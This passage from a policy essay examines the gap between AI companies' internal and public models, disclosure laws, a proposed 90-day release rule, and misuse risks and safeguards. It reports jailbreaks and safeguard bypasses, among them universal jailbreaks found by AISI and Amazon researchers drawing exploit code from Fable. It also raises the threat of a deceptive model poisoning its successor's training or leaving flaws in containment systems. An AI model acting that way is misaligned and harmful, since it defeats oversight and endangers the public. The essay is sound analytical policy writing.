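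In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he supports this with estimates from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The letter estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the year, and that more than 70 percent of its compute goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. An investor's estimates may be wrong, but they fit Patel's claim that outside customers are becoming less central to the business.

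In a 2026 interview study, half of the 20 AI researchers who addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of doing AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and the forecasts may reflect what the researchers have seen at one or two employers.

The incentives Patel describes have not yet stopped Anthropic from releasing new versions of Fable, even as its internal use has apparently grown.

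### What companies must disclose

Current laws require companies to disclose much more about models they release than about models they use only internally. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report.

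SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Neither these summaries nor those under New York's RAISE Act have to be independently verified.

The summaries cover risk, so a company could describe its risks accurately without disclosing when its staff started using a model or how much better it is than the one on sale. An official who read every summary might still not know how far public models lag behind internal ones.

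The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. It mainly regulates models that a developer places on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research could argue that most of the Act's duties don't apply.

Voluntary disclosure can also leave out important uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators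 implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement wasn't necessarily false, since 1.97 is less than 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the call was so close.

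A legislature can demand more information than the public gets. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he would like members of Congress to see METR's full assessment. They could read it in private, which would partly meet Anthropic's concern about helping competitors. But a subpoena covers one company at one time, and usually only the majority can issue one, so an opposition party could not rely on it.

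Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes more continuous oversight in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily started working with such evaluators. They would be well placed to track the lag, because they could see when staff got a new model and how they used it. What others learned about the lag would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

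### Patel's 90-day rule

Amodei also wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. One of his ideas is a waiting period after a company trains a new model, during which the company could not use that model to help develop a more capable one. Patel describes the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days at first, and possibly much longer later.

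In his essay of 2 December 2026, Patel accepts the waiting period but adds the condition that no model could help build its successor until the public had had access to it for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help researchers find alignment problems, show governments and the public what AI can do, reduce racing between companies, and prevent an extreme concentration of power inside the leading company. He wants the rule to cover the whole industry.

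Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the wait experimental. Neither the wait nor his legislative proposal requires the company to release anything.

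The last column of the table shows how much the three rules differ when applied to Mythos Preview. It counts from late February, when most Anthropic staff could use an early version, and treats Fable 5 as the model's public release.

| Rule | Length of wait | When the wait starts | Must the company release the model? | Earliest use in building a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own practice | 14 days | After training | No | Mid-March 2026 |
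| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | No | Late April to late May 2026 |
| Patel's proposed law | At least 90 days | On public release | Yes | 7 September 2026 |

Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have waited more than six months after its staff got the model. It would also have had a strong reason to release the model sooner, because each week it waited would have delayed the next model by a week. Under the other two rules, a company can wait out the period and then use the model for research indefinitely without showing it to anyone.

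Patel's rule leaves an important gap for people worried about concentrated power, because it restricts only the use of a model to build its successor. It discourages long periods of exclusive access but doesn't forbid them. An executive could still use an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign, look for weaknesses in a regulator's case, or advise a friendly president.

It would also need a definition of release. A company might offer the model at a price nobody could afford, or to so few customers at a time that hardly anyone used it. It might call each new model an update to an old one, so that the 90-day period never restarted. Regulators could set a minimum capacity and a maximum price, and define a new model by how much its test scores or training had changed. They would also need access to internal logs to check which models the researchers were using.

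### Too dangerous for the public, but safe enough for research?

Patel disagrees with employees who want to keep the strongest models inside their companies. If a company doesn't trust its safeguards to stop a determined customer from getting help with a biological weapon, he argues, it shouldn't trust them to supervise AI agents building the next AI. Those agents could poison the training data of future models or leave flaws in the systems meant to contain them. In his view, the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before using AI agents for this research.

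Whether Patel is right depends on what makes the model dangerous. His claim doesn't hold in general when the danger is misuse. A model might reliably do what its operator wants and also be able to design a deadly virus. If the company released it, millions of strangers could try to get around its safeguards, and a single success might be catastrophic. Inside the company, a few thousand identified employees would use it under contract, and the company could log every request. The company could reasonably consider the model safe enough for its researchers but too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards.

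The argument is much stronger when the danger comes from the model itself, as some of the employees fear. A model that deceives its supervisors can do more lasting damage with access to its successor's training than it can by answering customers' questions. If a company holds a model back for that reason, it makes little sense to use that model to build the next one.

Companies also can't assume that their internal use of models is better guarded than public use. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, AI researchers interviewed in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), warn, as Kwon and Casper do, that companies often run internal models without safeguards. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. However, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, which suggests that internal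 research with models of that generation was not reckless.

Patel's rule is easier to defend than the claim behind it, because it doesn't require a company to release the unrestricted version. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only once Fable had been available to the public. The company in the virus example could comply by selling a version that refused to discuss viruses. The rule would block its research only if no safeguard could make the model safe to sell, and in that case Patel would want the research to wait as well.

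The case for an exception is even weaker if the concern is concentrated power, because the company's leadership controls both the model and the logs of how staff use it.

### Replies to the proposal

Brinton had made a similar argument eight days before Patel. He would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. He doesn't think this would slow AI enough on its own, but considers it a clear policy that would let companies keep their revenue and the United States keep its lead over China. He also thinks hidden models intensify the race, because rivals who can't see what a competitor has may assume the worst and hurry.

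AdamYedidia, who replied to Patel on LessWrong the day after the essay appeared, was mostly persuaded. The essay made him more supportive of releasing very powerful models in 2027, although he would prefer to stop frontier development altogether. He is less convinced that a trouble-free period of public use would be good evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor.

Patel's own proposal contains a good reason for that doubt. He suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign adversaries couldn't use them for it while American companies waited. But if the public version refuses that work, 90 days of public use will reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves when doing it. Customers could still usefully discover whether the model lies, flatters or ignores instructions, but not whether it sabotages training runs.

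Releasing the model would probably help rivals in other ways too. A competitor could copy it through distillation, or use it for ordinary programming, which makes up much of AI research. A safeguard strict enough to prevent these uses would also block many paying customers. Sottiaux's comments about Astra suggest how much a competitor might gain, since the advantage he described was greatest while nobody else had the model.

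Among American companies, early release may do more good than harm for anyone who wants to spread power. Forethought worries about one developer pulling far ahead of the rest, and early release would make this harder. A company would still object to a rule that applied only to it. Amodei describes American frontier developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose its lead if it had to wait 90 days and its competitors didn't.

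Foreign competitors are a harder problem, because a US law wouldn't bind them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost exactly as long as Patel's wait. American companies wouldn't lose 90 days of progress with every model, since their researchers could keep working with older ones. But they would give up some of their lead, and perhaps most of it if AI now does as much of the research as METR thinks. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

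Patel's rule would also put more pressure on safety testing. At present a company can delay a release without slowing its research. If its next model depended on the release date, managers might push to release before the safeguards were ready, even though Patel wants companies to take the time they need. An outside body could reduce this pressure by deciding when the safeguards were good enough, but it would then have great influence over the pace of the whole industry.

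The proposal doesn't require companies to publish their models' weights, so a developer could still withdraw a model that proved dangerous, though it couldn't undo harm that users had already done with it.

### Measuring the lag

Much of the uncertainty about the lag comes from companies not publishing simple facts. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can collect some of them, but it covers one developer. Comparable figures from OpenAI, Google and others would show whether Anthropic is typical. For each frontier model, an evaluator would need to record:

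- the dates on which most staff, the first government users, vetted customers and the public could use it, along with the date on which any company's public model matched it
- its scores with and without safeguards, next to those of the best public model, with the same amount of inference compute for each
- the amount of compute that staff actually use, compared with what a newspaper or a parliamentary office could afford
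- its performance on work that courts, legislatures and reporters do, such as finding a flaw in an emergency decree or a suspicious payment in thousands of contracts

Dates are the easiest information to collect and the least sensitive. A rival learns little about how to train a model from the date employees started using it. Overall scores reveal more, but METR published them for several unreleased Anthropic models, so confidentiality doesn't rule out publishing them. A company that feared fresh scores would help its competitors could give them to an evaluator immediately and publish them a few months later.

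Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models. If an internal model and a public one both get nearly everything right on a test, the test can't show how far apart they are. Evaluators could instead give both models long, open-ended tasks and have experts judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

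An experiment could test whether the lag between internal and public models matters to the institutions meant to check power. Two teams of lawyers could prepare the same challenge to a government decision, one with the developer's internal model and the other with its public model, and retired judges could assess their work. If the judges couldn't tell the difference, a lag of several months would be tolerable for courts, though it might still be dangerous for the people defending the courts' computer networks.

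## Whether misuse can be prevented while access is broad

A shorter lag between internal and public models would get better models to courts and newspapers sooner, but criminals would get them at the same time. The harm would depend on what the models could do. It would be far greater if they helped one person build a biological weapon, which could kill a great many people, than if they gave a thousand people excellent legal advice, which would mostly lead to more lawsuits.

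### How harm grows with the number of users

Biological weapons are the hardest case for broad access. Suppose that *n* people try to misuse a model and each independently has a probability *p* of succeeding. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

As an illustration, if 1,000 people try to misuse a model and each has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. Better safeguards that cut each person's chance to 0.01 percent would lower that to about 10 percent. Vetting that let in only ten of the 1,000 would lower it to about 1 percent, even with the original safeguards. Imperfect safeguards are well worth having, but they offer much less protection when anyone can try.

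Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity use the same skills. Broader access to AI therefore means more attackers, but also more people who find and report flaws, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. The outcome depends largely on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the fix reaches users.

Wide access to legal analysis and political strategy does little direct harm, as Forethought argues. Persuasion is the most likely exception, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied it in large experiments. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that larger models were better at changing people's political views, and that techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But smaller open models trained for persuasion could rival bigger ones, so restricting frontier models wouldn't keep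 this skill from a determined propagandist. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who used a search engine, although AISI notes that other studies have found more worrying effects.

An opposition party, a court or a newsroom mostly needs legal and strategic help. All three also need to protect their networks, which involves finding and fixing flaws in their own systems. They rarely need to break into anyone else's, though a reporter investigating government spyware might. Almost none of them needs a model that can design a biological virus. A parliamentary committee reviewing a biodefence programme could use a model that explains the science and ask vetted experts about the rest.

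The institutions that check power have the least need for the capability that is most dangerous to share. But a frontier model has that capability along with the ones they do need, so broad access is safe only if safeguards can block the dangerous ones without blocking the rest.

### How well safeguards hold

When AISI's staff posed as attackers, they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. The answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

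Some safeguards have become much harder to beat, however. AISI describes two tests, six months apart, of leading systems' defences against biological misuse. In the first, an expert beat the safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. In the second, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, which is encouraging because novices most need a model's help with biology. But if the first attacker publishes the method, others can copy it without repeating that work until the developer fixes the weakness.

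Progress has been slower outside biology. AISI found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems, and that general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The strength of safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much work a developer puts into them, so they won't automatically improve as models become more capable.

The contrast is sharpest in cybersecurity. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and so has an interest in that comparison. But *UK AISI /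 CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint government report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.

AISI adds that removing an open model's refusals is inexpensive, so even a developer that works hard on safeguards can't rely on them after release. The case for broad access is therefore much stronger for a model hosted by a careful developer than for open weights with the same capabilities.

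### How much models help novices with biology

A model can answer a dangerous question without enabling anyone to build a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory test of this, a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

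Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Among people with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, and people with AI generally got further through the other procedures. They struggled most with a stage that required exact genetic sequences, which the models often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

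These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but they don't rule out a meaningful effect, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Studies of work done on a computer have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours for difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often did better than novices using them. The safeguards weren't much of an obstacle, since 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information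 that could also serve harmful purposes.

AISI likewise found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Its internal studies were less reassuring about practical work than the trial was, because novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though motivation could partly explain this, since keener participants may have asked more questions.

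Developers' own tests also point to a rising risk. Anthropic's trials found that Claude Opus 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues say this finding contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a 2.53-fold improvement for Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold improvement for the weaker Sonnet 4. It also lists a 2024 exercise in which teams that planned an attack with AI did no better than teams with only the web.

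The need for laboratory skill still seems to be a real barrier, but a weaker one for people who already have some. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but they could check this for only one task, and nearly all their participants were beginners. All the human trials described here used models from 2025 or earlier. Until someone repeats them with current models, it would be unwise to drop the biological safeguards based on the laboratory trial.

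### Hackers and defenders

The clearest records of serious misuse concern espionage. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Anthropic reported the first large-scale spying campaign that AI carried out almost entirely on its own in autumn 2025. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments and wants them to move faster on AI, so it has reason to stress the danger.

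Restricting public access would do little to stop well-funded spies, who can steal accounts, buy access through front companies or build their own tools. It might do more to stop ordinary criminals, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which people called "Black October", and an increase in reported hacks. Some of the disclosures presumably came from defenders using AI to find flaws before criminals did, so a count of disclosures can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

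Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without obvious disaster. He now says he largely stands by this but is nervous about it and expects an expensive period of adjustment. His argument is a useful counter to the most alarming predictions, but a month or two is a short trial, since attackers need time to build a new model into their operations and victims often take months to notice a break-in.

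When a software company repairs a flaw, the fix often becomes public before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which the same model, GLM-5.3, worked out a flaw in the Firefox browser from its fix and built an attack for about $1,000 of computing power. The attack let a website read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. That makes mass crime harder, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone targeting journalists, who open links from strangers as part of their job.

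Defenders have benefited too. Mozilla and others repaired flaws through Project Glasswing, but nobody has measured how many attacks those repairs prevented, so the benefit cannot be compared with the harm. Each published fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs, as the Firefox experiment showed, which makes the benefit harder to measure. Faster updates are a sensible investment regardless of who has access to the best models.

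### Why restriction buys time

Even a perfectly enforced restriction on today's best model stops working once somebody else publishes an equally capable one. AISI calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know about a capability but most malicious users can't yet use it.

Open models now trail closed ones by about half a year in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap in general capabilities has grown by the measure in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, with the best closed model's lead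 over the best open one rising from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026.

Reassuring test results can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested the open model Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never took full control, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. If the gap between open and closed models stays at about half a year, an open model might break into that network by the middle of 2027.

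Falling costs spread capabilities as well. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C(0) today, its cost after *t* years would be

C(t) = C(0) / 13^t

A task that costs $1 million today would therefore cost about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two. The rate of decline varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.23-fold a year for one mathematics test and 24.5-fold for another. The table shows how much this variation matters.

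| Annual fall in cost | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $1 million | $310,000 | $96,000 |
| 13-fold | $1 million | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 24.5-fold | $1 million | $41,000 | $1,700 |

At the slowest of these rates, a small criminal gang still couldn't afford the task after two years. At the fastest, almost anyone could.

These figures measure the cost of getting a result from AI, not whether anyone can download the weights of a model that produces it. If the only models good enough for a cyberattack are closed, a criminal with $5,900 still has to get past the developer's refusals and monitoring, however cheap the service becomes. But a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights at any time, and anyone with suitable hardware could run it without waiting for prices to fall. A benchmark score also leaves out much of what an attack requires, such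 as choosing a target and avoiding detection.

AISI notes that developing a system with a given level of capability also gets cheaper over time. As more organisations become able to build such a system, it becomes more likely that one of them will publish its weights or protect them badly. Open models then lower the price further. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

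Since restrictions on a model expire, protections elsewhere matter more in the long run. AI Frontiers lists several, including having sellers, such as synthetic biology services, control access to materials for dangerous weapons. A laboratory supplier that checks its customers can stop someone regardless of which model they used to plan the experiment. Restricting models in the meantime is most useful if governments use the extra months to put such checks in place.

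### Blocking the dangerous knowledge

One way to reconcile broad access with safety is to give everyone the same model but block the parts that are dangerous to share. This works best when harmful requests are easy to tell from harmless ones, and the errors can be serious when they aren't. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that an open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests in the company's tests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. If ten out of every 1,000 requests in sensitive fields were harmful, a model with those rates would let through about one harmful request and turn away about 183 harmless ones.

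Refusals would do more harm than good in legal or political work, where users lose a lot from them and society gains little. They could be worthwhile in virology. A court would hardly be affected if its model refused to discuss how to make viruses more infectious. A health reporter covering an outbreak might be affected, but could ask a scientist with vetted access.

Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reports early evidence that this can prevent harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, although nobody yet knows how precise the filtering can be. It would be especially useful for open-weight models, because the protection would not depend on refusals, which users can remove. Someone who had the missing material could still try to train the model on it, but would already know a good deal about biology.

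The approach doesn't suit cybersecurity nearly as well. To repair complicated software, a model has to understand how software fails, so removing all its ability to find flaws would make it worse at programming and at defending systems. Developers can block the final steps of an attack, but people who test their own systems sometimes need those steps too, so cybersecurity relies heavily on vetting users.

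Blocking also has to cover every way of using the model. Kembery and colleagues recommend that developers test each type of access separately, because a model that resists attack through a chat window may be easier to misuse when customers can train it further. An opposition party that wanted to train a model on its own policy papers might need more permissive access than the public, even for a harmless purpose. Kembery and colleagues also warn that attackers might use older, unprotected models to defeat the safeguards on newer ones.

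### Checking who the user is

Identity checks reduce the number of malicious users and make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. They also discourage people who fear that investigators could trace an attack to them. They do less against an employee with legitimate access, a spy with a convincing cover or a thief using somebody else's account.

How much the checks harm honest users depends on which uses they cover. If everyone had to show identification before using a frontier model, people hiding from a hostile government would have to choose between anonymity and good advice. It would be better to vary the checks by capability. Anyone could ask legal and political questions with an ordinary account, people testing network security would have to identify themselves, and only approved laboratories could use the models for advanced work in virology.

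Identity checks can also reveal less about the user. A press association could confirm to a developer that an account belongs to one of its members without saying which one. The developer could still ban the account for misuse, and the association could identify the user if a court ordered it to. For this to work, the association would have to check its members properly and keep its records safe.

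In their June 2026 essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez argue that society needs new institutions somewhere between secrecy and unrestricted release. They suggest well-funded nonprofits that would work at the frontier, train independent experts and responsibly share what they learn. Trusted researchers could also study a model's inner workings in a secure setting without taking a copy. Asawa and Gonzalez cite patents as one precedent, since they give inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how an invention works.

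Such institutions could give a legislature the technical advice it lacks, with less risk than publishing every model. But the legislature would still need its own access. A committee that wants to know whether an emergency decree is lawful needs a model on its own computers that afternoon, and a research institute can't provide that for every political question.

### What logging costs a newsroom or an opposition party

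Developers keep logs to spot misuse that no single request reveals. A user might split a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking questions, and only someone who could see them together would recognise it. After an attack, investigators can also use logs to learn what happened and which safeguard failed. Logs are less useful against a biological attack, because finding the culprit afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

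The same records are dangerous for people who investigate the powerful. A journalist who asks a model to summarise a leaked document may expose the source, even without naming them, if only three officials saw that version. An opposition party's questions would reveal which ministers it was investigating and which laws it planned to challenge. A judge's questions would reveal a ruling before it was published. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable and Mythos limits how long such records exist, but a month is long enough for a hacker or a government with a court order to obtain them.

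Logging users' questions can harm a newspaper even if nothing leaks. If its reporters believe that an AI company or a ministry might read their questions, they will keep their most sensitive stories away from the model, and AI will be least useful for the investigations that matter most.

Automated scanning and court control over who reads the transcripts would reduce this problem. A developer could go further and delete every request that its software doesn't flag, or let an institution hold its own encrypted logs. But a developer that has deleted the requests can't look back for a pattern it missed, and an institution that holds its own logs might destroy evidence of its own wrongdoing. This loss of safety is probably acceptable for legal and political work, where misuse does less damage. It isn't acceptable for advanced biology, but few journalists or politicians would need to make such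 requests anyway.

The most private option is still an open-weight model on the institution's own computers, which leaves no logs with a developer. A newsroom could use one to read leaked documents, and use a closed, logged model for less sensitive work, such as checking its website's code. The newsroom would need suitable hardware and someone who could run the open-weight model securely, because a badly protected server could expose a source as easily as a developer's log.

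The risks in biology and cybersecurity might justify a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, but a ban would also deprive newspapers and opposition parties of legal and strategic help from future models that they could run privately. If developers can learn to train models without dangerous biological knowledge, they could publish those models' weights with far less risk, and these institutions would lose almost nothing they need.

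## Who grants access and who can withdraw it

A newsroom can keep using an open-weight model on its own computer even if the government dislikes the newsroom, whereas using a closed model requires continuing permission. In the United States in 2026, that permission increasingly depended on the president's administration as well as the developer. The executive could therefore weaken a guarantee meant to help other institutions check its power, just when those institutions needed it.

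### What the June order gives, and to whom

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for the voluntary framework that lets the government use the models with the strongest cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The test for which models count is classified, but a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. The developer and the government select the trusted partners together, according to the Federal Register text.

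Forethought wants its trusted actors to be people who can watch the government and the developer. The order instead calls for trusted partners who will "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, which suggests software companies, banks and power suppliers.

Under another provision, the Department of Homeland Security must help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks to get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". The order uses "agencies" to mean executive bodies, so this provision doesn't cover Congress or the federal courts, and it doesn't mention political parties. The president's opponents might get some access through the states they govern, but a state that got a model to defend its networks couldn't count on using it to prepare a lawsuit against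 the president.

Congress or a court could still become a trusted partner, because the order doesn't define the term. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so if the House of Representatives asked for early access and officials refused, the House couldn't use the order to challenge them.

A developer could still give the House early access, since the framework is voluntary, but it might hesitate to do so against the administration's wishes. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order doesn't penalise companies that stay out of the framework. But they warn that such companies may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or want to become trusted partners.

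The order's ban on licensing is also narrower than it looks. It says only that the section on frontier models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence, and a later clause preserves every power other laws give agencies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence.

### An unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing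 models with foreign governments.

The government has good reasons to keep the test secret. If it published the test, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills worried officials most. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners. If those rules are secret, a bank or a newspaper can't tell whether officials applied them fairly, and a legislature can't find out whether it was excluded deliberately or by oversight.

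Meanwhile, the executive has been increasing its own use of AI. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a presidential directive that also calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies. But the Senate still barred its offices from using AI agents. The branches' access therefore differs partly because of the executive's priorities and partly because of Congress's own caution.

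### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

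The directive didn't bar Americans from using the models, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

| Date | Government action | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Any customer | Vetted Glasswing partners |
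| 12 June | Requires a licence for foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Exempts approved organisations, for Mythos 5 only | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Withdraws the controls | Any customer, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The trouble began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that other companies had also warned the government about ways to bypass the safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously to Amazon's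 concerns.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the directive. His letter allowed organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) describes the recipients as major companies and government agencies. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and institutions, but it was unclear which ones. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

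For 18 days in June, the executive could have denied a legislature or a newspaper the country's best public model. For the last few of those days, it also controlled the list of who could use the more powerful version. No report suggests that it wanted to silence anyone. The list was meant to help defend networks, and Congress and the press lost access to Fable along with everyone else. But a less scrupulous administration could use the same powers against its critics, and outsiders would struggle to notice if they couldn't see the list.

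Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable back the next day. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

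Anthropic also offered the executive branch more access than before. It promised designated government partners expanded early use of models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Its staff would work alongside government testers, and it would set aside significant computing power for their tests and research. Ordinary customers got a slightly more restricted product, because the new safeguard against Amazon's technique also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic announced no matching offer to Congress or the courts.

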